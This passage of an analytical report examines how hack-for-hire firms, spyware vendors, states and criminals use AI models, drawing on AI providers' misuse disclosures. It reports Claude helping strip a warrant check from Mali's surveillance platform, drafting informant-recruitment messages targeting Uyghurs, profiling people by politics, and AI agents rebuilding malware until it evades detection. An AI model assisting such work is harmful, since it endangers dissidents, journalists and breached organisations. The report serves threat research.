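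Azari also pleaded guilty, and in November 2023 a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 80 months in prison. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, documents stolen in his climate project reached the press and led to articles about the state investigations of Exxon. Before his case, the Citizen Lab had been unable to prove that the hackers were the source of press leaks. In April 2016 the *Wall Street Journal* had quoted a private email inviting campaigners to the January meeting, and all but two of its recipients were Dark Basin targets, but this evidence was only suggestive.

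The courts have yet to establish who paid for that project. Prosecutors have charged another Israeli private investigator, Amit Forlit, with running a hacking operation for a Washington lobbying group that wanted to thwart environmental lawsuits, according to SEJ's *Suspect in Hacking of Climate Activists Is Extradited to New York*. Britain extradited Forlit at the start of April 2026. *Accused hacker of climate activists extradited to US for trial* (Clark, 2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty and was released on a $1 million bond. He was still awaiting trial in October, according to SEJ's *The Israeli Private Eye at the Heart of a Climate Hacking Scandal* (2026).

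A source told Reuters, as quoted by Lawfare, that American authorities believe DCI Group, a lobbying firm then working for Exxon, compiled the list of targets and gave it to an Israeli detective, who outsourced the hacking. Exxon denies involvement, according to SEJ's *US Trial Could Reveal Who Paid Hackers To Target Exxon Climate Critics*.

So far the courts have mostly punished middlemen and have not reached the hackers in India. In September 2026, two US senators and a congressman asked the Commerce Department to put BellTroX, CyberRoot and the former Appin on the Entity List. They wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) that the hackers "continue to operate with impunity". CyberRoot and the former Appin did not respond to requests for comment, and reporters could not reach BellTroX, according to 93.5 The Lloyd.

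The lawmakers also complained that executives connected to one of the groups had won an Indian court order to take down a Reuters investigation worldwide, and that people connected to the firms were suing Google, Meta, Microsoft and *The New Yorker*. Much of what the public knows about this business comes from journalists and technology companies, and lawsuits like these give them a reason to publish less.

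### Meta's takedowns

Hackers for hire often use social media to study and approach their targets, so platforms can see parts of an operation that its victims can't. In December 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed seven companies and groups that it called "surveillance-for-hire" entities. Their targets were in more than 100 countries, and Meta warned about 50,000 people, as Agranovich and Dvilyanski (2021), in *Taking Action Against the Surveillance-For-Hire Industry*, report. They divide the work into three stages:

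1. Reconnaissance. The firm silently profiles the target from social media, blogs, news, forums and other online records, often with software that automates the collection.
2. Engagement. It contacts the target, or people close to the target, to build trust, get information and persuade them to click on a link or open a file.
3. Exploitation. It steals passwords with fake login pages, or uses malicious links to take over devices.

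Some firms carry out all three stages and others specialise. Agranovich and Dvilyanski argue that public debate concentrates on the last stage, although stopping a firm during either of the first two would prevent the break-in. Meta had also changed its warnings to tell people what kind of targeting it had detected, based on these stages. The 50,000 people Meta warned may therefore include some whom a firm had only profiled, and the figure is certainly not a count of people hacked.

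Meta's category is also wider than hack-for-hire. According to The Register (2021), BellTroX had the most accounts of the seven, about 400 of roughly 1,500. But the list included Cytrox, a spyware vendor, and Black Cube, a private intelligence firm, with about 300 each.

The next round of takedowns, in December 2022, included more than 40 accounts belonging to CyberRoot. Udayavani reported that the firm had used the accounts for phishing and for fake personas meant to win people's trust. According to The Record's *Spyware and surveillance-for-hire industry growing globally*, CyberRoot also managed its phishing links with Branch, an ordinary marketing tool.

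Meta removed about 130 Candiru accounts in the same round. According to Meta's *Threat Report on the Surveillance-for-Hire Industry* (2022), Candiru seems to have used them to test its spyware on its own accounts and devices, and Meta had not seen it target any real users with them. Candiru lost more accounts than CyberRoot, even though CyberRoot was the one deceiving people on the platform.

In the last quarter of 2023, Meta acted against networks tied to eight more firms in Italy, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. CyberScoop's *Meta details actions against eight spyware firms* describes them as spyware companies that were studying targets and testing exploits, so these actions add little to what is known about hack-for-hire.

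The removals don't seem to have put BellTroX out of business. Its website went down in June 2020, around the time the Citizen Lab exposed it, but when Meta found its 400 accounts a year and a half later, hackers linked to the firm were still trying to access lawyers' files. Google's 2022 analysis *Countering hack-for-hire groups* linked former employees of Appin and BellTroX to Rebsec, a newer firm that openly advertised corporate espionage. Banning a firm's accounts doesn't stop its hackers from taking their phishing skills to another company.

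### Google's findings in three countries

Google has tracked the Indian hackers since 2012 and found that they also worked with freelancers, so even a complete list of a firm's employees would miss some of the people doing its hacking. In one recent campaign, an Indian operator targeted an IT company in Cyprus, a school or university in Nigeria, a financial technology company in the Balkans and a shopping company in Israel. Government hackers usually have a more coherent set of targets. The Citizen Lab at first suspected that a state was behind Dark Basin, but changed its mind because the targets were so varied.

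A Russian group, known publicly as Void Balaur, sold its services to almost anyone. Its public website listed prices for breaking into email and social media accounts. Its targets included journalists, European politicians, non-profit organisations, and people in Russia and neighbouring countries who appeared to be ordinary citizens. Another group, based in the United Arab Emirates, mainly targeted government, educational and political organisations in the Middle East and North Africa, including the Palestinian party Fatah. It had spent at least five years developing its own phishing software, while many of its competitors used free tools.

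These differences probably affect how much AI would help each firm. The Emirati group already had software to automate some of its work, so a model that can program would save it less work than it would save a firm with no developers.

### Which parts of the work could a language model do?

The best-documented operations are too old to show whether these firms use AI. Azari's ended in September 2019, the emails Reuters obtained stop in 2020, and the main Google and Meta investigations date from 2021 and 2022. None of the cases described above involves a hack-for-hire firm using a frontier model, but almost all of them predate the wide use of capable chatbots. The lawmakers who wrote in September 2026 that the Indian hackers were still active did not mention AI. Anthropic caught S2T using its models to profile people, which resembles reconnaissance but doesn't show that S2T hacked anyone.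 The claim that AI helps hack-for-hire firms is therefore inferred from the kind of work they do.

The inference that language models would help hack-for-hire firms is fairly strong for the first two stages, reconnaissance and engagement. Reconnaissance is largely reading and summarising public information about a person, sometimes from sources in several languages. During engagement, staff invent a persona, write in its voice and keep up a correspondence, possibly with many people at once. Language models do all of this well. The exploitation stage also begins with a persuasive message, but the firm then needs working websites and someone to log in with the stolen passwords.

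Meta's three stages don't include making sense of the stolen mail. A German detective who paid Appin about $3,000 in 2012 received all of his target's communications within three days, which someone then had to read. When private emails from critics of the German payments company Wirecard appeared on a leak website, the Citizen Lab thought a second, more sophisticated group might have compiled them, because the writing and organisation charts were too good for Dark Basin. A firm with a language model might be able to read and compile stolen mail itself and charge clients for the work.

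Models could also give clients with small budgets better service. The quality of Dark Basin's messages varied widely between sets of targets, and Citizen Lab researchers suspected that this depended partly on what the client paid. Careful, personal messages take time, so a firm reserves them for its best customers. If a model can write them in seconds, one party to a divorce could get something close to what a large company gets. The Citizen Lab found private individuals among the targets, apparently because of divorces and other legal matters. Models would also make takedowns less disruptive for the firms, since replacing a deleted persona would take fewer hours of work.

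There are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Kert Davies clicked on links in messages as clumsy as the one about pokes, so bad English did not always protect the targets. Dark Basin succeeded partly through repeated attempts, which it could already afford. A junior employee earned $370 a month, so replacing one with a model would save a firm little compared with what it charged for a single account. The firm would have to gain from better messages or more targets, and more targets are useful only if clients will pay for them. A model also can't supply private knowledge of who trusts whom, which Dark Basin probably got from its client or a middleman. Controlled trials of AI assistance are a better guide to the size of the gain than these old cases.

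AI might also take business away from the firms. Azari paid hackers because he needed people to write and send the messages, track the replies and break into the accounts. An investigator with a capable model might do more of this alone, and some clients might not need an investigator. The firms would still keep clients at a distance from the crime and offer staff whom American police have not been able to arrest, and many clients may be paying mainly for that. But if enough clients do the work themselves, hacking could increase even as the firms lose customers.

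## What have AI companies caught these firms doing with their models?

AI providers have the most direct evidence of how commercial firms use AI because they can see what people ask their models to do. Most of the relevant cases come from Anthropic, whose September 2026 misuse report covers ten surveillance operations that it disrupted between January and July. Only one of the ten involves a named commercial vendor, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. The firm, or somebody working for it, used Claude to sort social media users by their politics and to write posts for invented people. Anthropic did not catch it breaking into anyone's phone or computer.

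All ten operations involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, not the company's more powerful Fable or Mythos models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Much of the work was reading posts, translating messages and writing fairly ordinary software.

### S2T's profiling platform

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic concluded that S2T, or somebody acting on its behalf, was responsible. Public sources suggest that S2T is an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools. Anthropic didn't say how confident it was in this attribution, although it did for some of its other cases.

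The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time. Claude estimated each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, and rated its confidence in each estimate. The platform used six demographic groups: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. It also recorded where members of the diaspora were and whether they supported or opposed the government.

The results went into briefings in formal Arabic that looked like official government documents. The briefings scored sentiment separately for each Gulf nationality and recommended messages for rebutting views the customer disliked. Anthropic did not identify any customers but thinks they were probably Arabic speakers in the Gulf. There may have been more than one customer, because the operator was preparing several systems under different brand names.

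S2T's platform classified individual users, which could let an agency look up its opponents abroad. This made it more dangerous than a poll, which could give a government similar averages without putting anyone in danger. The classifications could also be wrong, because a model that reads a few posts may mistake sarcasm for support. Anthropic published no figures on their accuracy.

Claude also wrote posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for invented people, some meant to pass as supporters of the Iranian regime and others as its opponents. Anthropic also found more than 255 synthetic social media accounts and suggested that the operator was stockpiling them for later use.

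These accounts may not all have been meant to go online. Anthropic lists the invented account names as part of a synthetic training corpus, which would normally mean artificial data for developing software, and does not think anyone had used them in an operation. A post in the voice of a student in Tehran could help test whether the platform recognises young people, or it could make a fake profile look real.

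### The leaked brochure

S2T had already offered potential customers a much more intrusive product. *When your “friends” spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023) describes a confidential 93-page brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories found among more than 500,000 leaked documents from the Colombian military. The journalists traced the brochure to S2T by matching its graphics and technical terms with those on the company's website. S2T did not respond to their requests for comment.

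The product covered all three stages in Meta's breakdown of surveillance for hire. For reconnaissance, S2T offered to build profiles from social media and track people by combining location data from phone apps with other records, such as housing registries. Police or intelligence officers would then use fake accounts, which S2T called avatars, to engage the target by sending a friend request or joining a closed group. Finally, an automated phishing tool could install malware remotely. One illustration showed an operator switching on a target's camera.

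In a cover letter to Colombian military intelligence, S2T listed "anti-government activists" alongside terrorists and cyber criminals as people its customers might want to watch. One diagram in the brochure started from a database of known activists, and a sample report profiled a former journalist at an Israeli news site.

Anthropic considers its findings independent corroboration of the 2023 investigation, because the profiling and personas closely match what S2T was advertising. Companies often exaggerate in sales documents, but here somebody was building the product. The findings are therefore good evidence for that part of the brochure, though much weaker evidence for the phishing and malware, neither of which Anthropic saw. It caught the platform at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets before the ban.

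The purpose of the invented people is also uncertain. Anthropic suggests that their posts might have made fake accounts more credible to targets, which would help an agent get into a private group. But S2T had also advertised influence campaigns, in which operators pick a local political issue, work out what a group thinks about it, and have a network of fake accounts like and share one another's posts. Sentiment scores, counternarratives and invented people on both sides of a conflict would suit such a campaign at least as well, and the platform might have done both.

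S2T had an established business before it used Claude, so it probably had buyers for anything it built. Rueckert reports that the firm dates from 2002 and claims dozens of clients on five continents. Trade data suggest that one of its subsidiaries sent a shipment to Bangladesh's military intelligence agency in late 2021 or early 2022. A former employee said that the firm had long pitched active intelligence-gathering to states and private clients.

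It is harder to tell how much Claude added. S2T had been advertising face recognition, language processing and the mapping of public opinion for years, with examples from February 2020. Claude may have made this work cheaper or better, especially in Persian and Arabic, but it did not give S2T a new kind of product. Fake accounts weren't new to the industry either. In January 2023, Meta sued another surveillance company, Voyager Labs, for allegedly collecting data on 600,000 users through 38,000 fake Facebook accounts, far more than S2T's 255.

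### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

In Mali, a single Claude subscriber working with the state intelligence service did the job of a surveillance contractor, apparently without a company. The subscriber was probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako. Anthropic says the consultant used Claude for most of the engineering on a national surveillance platform called Lakana 360. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile operators, which have about 25 million SIM cards between them.

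The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards, flag anyone who uses encryption or a virtual private network, and infer that people have held a secret meeting. It has watch lists of people tied to particular areas, and it can match people against the national biometric registry. Intelligence officers can enter any phone number and get a dossier, written by a language model, on the person who uses that number.

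Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. The component that writes the dossiers had a warrant requirement, but the consultant asked for it to be removed. After that, the check was off by default and the system could keep its data indefinitely. Anthropic does not mention Claude refusing anything in this case. On a larger project, another engineer or a lawyer might have objected, though perhaps without effect.

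Claude helped design and program the platform, but it did not analyse the dossiers. The intelligence service runs the platform on its own premises with local language models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's development work with Claude but left the deployed system running.

The figure of 25 million measures the platform's coverage, not how many people the intelligence service has investigated. Some people have more than one SIM card, and Anthropic does not say how many dossiers there are. The potential harm is still severe. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society, and the platform could make such people easier to find.

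Of the commercial cases, this one probably shows the largest gain from AI, because one person did work that would normally take a team of engineers. But the consultant also needed the state, because a platform like this is useless without data from mobile networks and government registries. A lone hacker would have to steal that data, whereas an intelligence service can demand it.

It also isn't clear what Mali would have done without Claude. Its intelligence service might have hired more engineers or bought a system from a foreign company. In that case, the surveillance would have happened anyway, and Claude saved Mali money and perhaps lost a vendor a sale. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient, rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. But lower costs could matter a great deal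 to a poor country, where price may be the main obstacle to monitoring everybody.

### Two suspected contractors in China

Anthropic suspects that contractors ran two of the Chinese operations it disrupted. In the more aggressive one, the operator tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group from China's Xinjiang region. Some Uyghur fighters had joined the new Syrian army, in units that the Chinese government designates as terrorist.

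The operator used other software to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. It then used Claude to turn the messages into structured records in Chinese and to profile people who might be vulnerable because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned with their cause. The operator looked in particular for people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that using those relatives as leverage would require help from China's domestic security services.

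Claude then helped run a recruitment effort that lasted several days and included offers of payment. It drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. In the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, it also checked the messages for mistakes in dialect, military terms and psychology. The operator did not speak Arabic and, without Claude, would have needed a fluent speaker they could trust with a covert operation. Anthropic does not say that anyone agreed to become an informant.

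Hack-for-hire firms similarly invent personas to try to win a target's trust. The Syrian operation is direct evidence that a language model can help with this work, even in a language the operator doesn't know. The operator wanted information from the targets, and Anthropic describes no attempt to break into their devices, so the case doesn't show whether a model can help with that stage.

Claude declined several of the most serious requests, including ones for covert interrogation and large-scale fake personas, but it helped with the profiling, the recruitment messages and plans to suppress Uyghur media abroad. Those plans targeted journalists, especially at the *Uyghur Post*, with networks of automated accounts and coordinated complaints to platforms.

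The operator also drafted bids and brochures to sell surveillance platforms to Chinese government bureaus. This is the best evidence that the operator was a contractor, since an intelligence officer would have little reason to write them. But the choice of targets fits China's state security services, which could have run the operation themselves. Anthropic has only low confidence that this was a contractor working for state security.

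It has medium confidence that a contractor ran the other operation, which monitored public opinion for Chinese officials. Each day, the operator's system took in 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles. Claude scored them for political sensitivity, rewrote them in official terminology and turned them into government briefings. The briefings presented dissidents, labour and student activists, ethnic minorities and foreign media as threats to political stability. Some recommended enforcement measures that only a state could carry out.

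Anthropic records no refusals in this operation, which ran with little human involvement and had its own operating manual. The amount of material was not large, since one person could read 30 articles in a day. Claude mostly saved the contractor the wages of an analyst or two, and Anthropic did not consider any of the capabilities novel. The operation was unusual in how thoroughly the operator had built a model into a routine office process.

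Claude seems to have refused most readily when the request itself was plainly harmful, but much of a contractor's work doesn't look harmful. People translate messages, summarise news and build databases for all sorts of reasons, and a model may lack information about who will read the result. Anthropic found a similar weakness in an Iranian state case, where Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of the surveillance software.

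### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

OpenAI has also found people trying to sell surveillance to governments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user, possibly in China, who wanted help with promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe". The tool would supposedly scan six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user said it was for a government client. OpenAI could not verify that any Chinese agency had used the tool, and the user did not use ChatGPT for the monitoring. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had reported on a similar listening tool, which the operators claimed was for Chinese security forces.

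These users wanted help with design and marketing, much as the operator in the Syrian case wanted help with bids and brochures. A better sales pitch harms nobody directly, but it could help a small contractor win government work, and any surveillance that followed might run on systems that no AI provider can see.

The OpenAI case that comes closest to involving a commercial contractor is about propaganda. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, which was working for provincial governments. OpenAI did not name the company. The team posed as Americans angry that data centres were raising electricity prices. It also asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks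 on Li. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response.

A separate group of accounts asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would automatically collect posts by "key persons", analyse them and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not explain how to collect it. The users' vocabulary suggested a connection to China's public security system. OpenAI could not establish whom they worked for, so it is unclear whether this was a contractor's project.

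Besides hacking, private firms sell covert influence, and they now use AI for that too. Anthropic banned accounts linked to LKM Company, a French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites, and to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company. BBS sold access to a platform that ran about a thousand fake accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a for-hire operator in Pakistan and a user who drafted commercial proposals for interference campaigns in Africa on behalf of the Russian network Rybar. The most ambitious proposal had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000.

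None of these three OpenAI reports includes a case study of a spyware vendor or hack-for-hire firm. The company's August 2026 disclosure concerned a Russian influence network (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). Its October disclosure concerned Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

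According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers who used AI in the last quarter of 2025 became more productive in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. These gains would be valuable to hack-for-hire firms, which routinely do reconnaissance and social engineering, and to spyware vendors, which depend on malware development. But the finding is about threat actors in general and doesn't show that commercial firms were among those that gained.

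### Ten cases, one named vendor

The ten surveillance cases that Anthropic published involved these types of actor:

| Type of actor | Cases | What they used Claude for |
|---|---:|---|
| Named commercial vendor | 1 | Profiling social media users and writing personas (S2T) |
| Independent consultant | 1 | Building Mali's surveillance platform |
| Suspected contractors | 2 | Trying to recruit informants in Syria; writing briefings on public opinion for Chinese officials |
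| State bodies or units linked to them | 3 | Compiling files on religious leaders; monitoring dissidents for Chinese police and state security; building surveillance tools for Iranian agencies |
| Iran-linked actors with no institution named | 3 | Profiling Israelis and Jewish organisations; tracking US naval forces and designing a domestic surveillance system; building malware and phishing pages |

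One of these cases covers three Chinese operations and another covers two Iranian units. Counting these separately would bring the total to 13 operations, and S2T would still be the only named vendor.

The commercial share may be larger than one in ten. Counting the consultant and the two suspected contractors would make it four in ten. The three Iran-linked actors could also be contractors. One of them was developing software for Iranian state systems, and governments often hire private companies for that kind of work. If all three were contractors, the share would be seven in ten. But Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so none of these figures is an estimate of how much misuse is commercial.

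In the introduction to its surveillance cases, Anthropic lists "commercial spyware vendors" among the actors it disrupted. The only vendor it names in the cases is S2T, which it calls a commercial intelligence vendor. The published cases do not show that several makers of phone spyware used Claude, although the introduction could give that impression.

Three of the ten cases involved malware or phishing tools. Anthropic linked all three to Iran and none to a commercial vendor. It also published a separate set of hacking cases, but describes none of the actors in them as spyware vendors or hack-for-hire firms. It describes them as suspected state groups, criminals seeking money and politically motivated individuals.

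The nearest connection to the spyware trade is DarkSword, an iPhone exploit chain that the Turkish vendor PARS Defense has used. Anthropic found it in the toolkit of a Russian espionage operator who was using Claude to automate much of an operation. The operator used AI to maintain and modify the tools, but Anthropic does not say that Claude wrote the exploits. If the chain came from a commercial developer, the known use of AI was by that developer's customer.

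Spyware vendors may be missing from AI companies' reports because they avoid hosted models for their most sensitive work. If a vendor showed a valuable zero-day to a hosted model, the AI company could ban the account and warn the software's maker. Hack-for-hire firms have less to hide from a provider, since a phishing message is not a trade secret, but they too could run models on their own computers, as Mali's intelligence service does.

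Another possibility is that both kinds of firm use hosted models undetected. A vendor's questions might resemble a legitimate security researcher's, and a request to write a polite email to a lawyer looks even more innocent. S2T's work may have been easier to spot because there are few legitimate reasons to sort Iranian exiles by their politics.

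## Do spies, criminals and lone hackers get more out of AI?

Anthropic's published hacking cases include no spyware vendor or hack-for-hire firm, but Claude helped the attackers they do include a great deal. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted a Russian espionage group, a team in China that included two undergraduates, several criminals and one political activist. In most of these operations, Claude carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, whereas S2T had used it to sort people and write posts.

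In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, the company had found the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated. The approach spread partly because anyone can download an agent framework, which is software that lets a model run hacking tools, read the results and decide what to try next. Developers made many of these frameworks to help organisations test their own defences.

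### Two espionage operations

Anthropic's attribution of the Russian operation fits public reporting about Midnight Blizzard, a group that has spied on Western governments for years. In this operation it targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole mail from at least eight, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

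The group used AI at every stage, although people still made each decision about whom to target. It could presumably break into ministries before it had Claude, so the main gains were probably in speed and staffing. Spyware vendors would be interested in how the group's AI agents checked whether security products were detecting its malware, and rebuilt any program that was caught until it went undetected. Detection normally slows an attacker down, but Anthropic thinks that, at least in theory, a capable group could now recover faster than defenders can respond. The same approach would help vendors less when a patch breaks an exploit, because finding a new flaw is much harder than disguising an old program.

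The Chinese group probably worked from Changsha, in Hunan province. One member had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took students' personal data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

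The group also searched continuously for new software flaws, even while its members were away. It found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them on its own test machines. Its work on network appliances produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. In all of 2025, Google found 14 zero-days that attackers had used against edge devices. A dozen leads a month is a lot for a group that includes students, though the two figures measure different things because a possible flaw may turn out to be useless.

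This is the published case closest to what a spyware vendor or exploit broker does. Anthropic calls it an espionage operation and does not describe the group as a company. The flaws were in security software and network equipment, so the case is not evidence that AI can produce an exploit chain for a phone.

### Criminals gain from volume

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic banned several clusters of accounts run by people it suspects are affiliates. These operators took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also broke into suppliers of online business software to steal from the suppliers' customers. One of these break-ins exposed about 200 organisations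 and another exposed thousands.

One of the affiliates went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says operators like these often don't understand the systems they are robbing. They give the model a general goal and leave it to work out the details.

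Other criminals used AI to attack many victims quickly. A Russian-speaking extortionist tried the same approach on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a similarly quick theft by another attacker who was after money.

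Anthropic argues that AI lowers an attacker's costs but leaves the possible payoff about the same, so more targets become worth attacking. This especially suits thieves, because a gang that can attack ten times as many companies has ten times as many chances of a ransom. But a government that bought spyware to read ten people's messages has no use for a thousand more break-ins, and a hack-for-hire firm has no use for any that its clients won't pay for.

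AI does not account for all of this damage. In several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic investigated, a person directed every step. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and Anthropic has not estimated how much less the group's affiliates would have stolen without Claude.

### One activist and 42 targets

In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, using AI access stolen from Anthropic's customers. With Claude's help, the activist also developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the exploit worked on at least four sites.

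The stolen data included about 140,000 records revealing people's political opinions, lists of party donors and members, and students' applications, some from minors. The activist combined this data with tens of millions of entries from breaches by other people and built a search engine for it. Visitors to the activist's dark-web sites could then search by name for people affiliated with the political movement.

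The activist had no state to demand data from phone companies, as the consultant in Mali did, and so stole data or reused what others had stolen. The result was much cruder than the Malian platform because it could not be used to listen to calls. But it exposed people to anyone with a grudge, and the activist needed no client or government to make it.

### Exploits that AI helped to write

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems through a web browser. Google found the exploit and worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw. An Atlantic Council article on AI and the spyware industry mistakenly places the flaw in Google's products.

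Google is highly confident that the criminals used an AI model, but does not think it was Google's own model, Gemini. The code read like a textbook, with long explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently invented. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second step of a two-step login. It relied on a mistaken assumption about trust that a programmer had built into the tool. Google notes that conventional flaw-finding software tends to miss such errors, while language models are good at spotting them. Exploit chains for phones mostly rely on memory-handling errors, so this exploit is weak evidence about what AI could do for a spyware vendor.

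The criminals may never have used the exploit. Google's discovery may have stopped them, and according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), their own errors probably also interfered. AI had helped them with what is usually the hardest step, but they still had trouble with an easier one.

Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean state hacking group, send AI models thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check exploits of those flaws. Google thinks the group could not practically have built up so many exploits without AI.

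By November, Google had evidence of an attacker who had automated the whole process. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system that took new patches for popular web applications, worked out which flaws they fixed, and wrote and launched exploits without human input. It was described as a pilot in Russian notes, and its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It attacked flaws that already had patches, so it mainly threatened organisations that were slow to update.

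Google and its incident-response company, Mandiant, also saw several groups, including criminals and suspected Chinese spies, using open-source agent frameworks during break-ins. One group linked to China was building its own framework. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) likewise reports growing use of AI by state and criminal groups. Spyware vendors and hack-for-hire firms again do not appear in the published accounts.

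Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. If attackers' use of AI caused much of that rise, vendors may account for part of it, but a monthly total doesn't show who used the exploits or how they found them. Markovic also reports that defenders face large numbers of AI-written exploits that don't work, so someone who can tell which ones work still has an advantage.

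Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that none of the weaknesses involved was new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The rise may still be small compared with the number of flaws that AI is uncovering. Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with those discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

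### Has intent replaced skill?

Anthropic concludes from its cases that criminals and states now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. Google has come to a similar view. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that both criminals and states are using AI to automate and scale their attacks. If these companies are right, trained staff no longer set commercial intrusion firms apart.

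Official opinion was very different in January 2024, when the NCSC, in a two-year forecast, judged highly capable states best placed to use AI in advanced operations. It rated uplift on a rising scale of minimal, moderate, "uplift" and significant.

| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, activists |
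|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing and password theft | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Getting data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The forecast in the fourth row has proved the least accurate. The NCSC expected AI to give attackers of any kind almost no help in moving from the first computer they break into to the valuable ones on the same network. The ShinyHunters affiliates had AI do much of this work, in systems they often did not understand. Most of Anthropic's cases date from just after the forecast period, though, and the NCSC had assumed that AI would make no transformative breakthrough.

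In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* still judged that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, at least in the near term, and that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. The second judgement may hold, because the attacks that have run without people mostly exploited known flaws and stolen passwords. The assessment also predicted that commercial intrusion firms would "almost certainly" build AI into their products. S2T's profiling platform is an example, though it does not break into devices.

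Anthropic's cases are good evidence that one person or a small team can now do work that used to take many people. They are weaker evidence that the person no longer needs skill, because Anthropic usually can't tell what an attacker could do before using AI. The Hunan student, who had a security internship, was not a beginner. The activist built a custom scanning tool and might have been an experienced programmer. The provider's records could look similar whether an expert delegated work to a model to save time or a novice delegated it because they had no choice.

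Groups using similar methods also differed in how professionally they operated. The Russian group had a system for keeping its malware hidden, but a ShinyHunters affiliate exposed a server's address and several passwords. The operator of the automated exploit system left its server open to investigators, and the criminals with the zero-day seem to have bungled its use. A data thief who plans to announce the theft anyway can be somewhat careless, but a spyware vendor can't, because its customers are paying for secrecy and one mistake can lose it an expensive exploit.

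Anthropic acknowledges that none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. They relied on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment, exposed services and phishing. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that AI models that got into real systems by themselves during security evaluations in the summer of 2026 also used mostly basic means. No lone hacker in these published cases used AI to break into a fully updated phone. The Russian group had a phone exploit chain, DarkSword, but other attackers had used it before.

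Anthropic's claim therefore holds up fairly well for poorly defended organisations and online accounts, but remains unproven for the hardest targets. This is worse for hack-for-hire firms than for spyware vendors, because one person with a model can increasingly carry out the kind of break-in that hack-for-hire firms sell. AI has not yet been shown to let amateurs break into the devices that spyware vendors sell access to.

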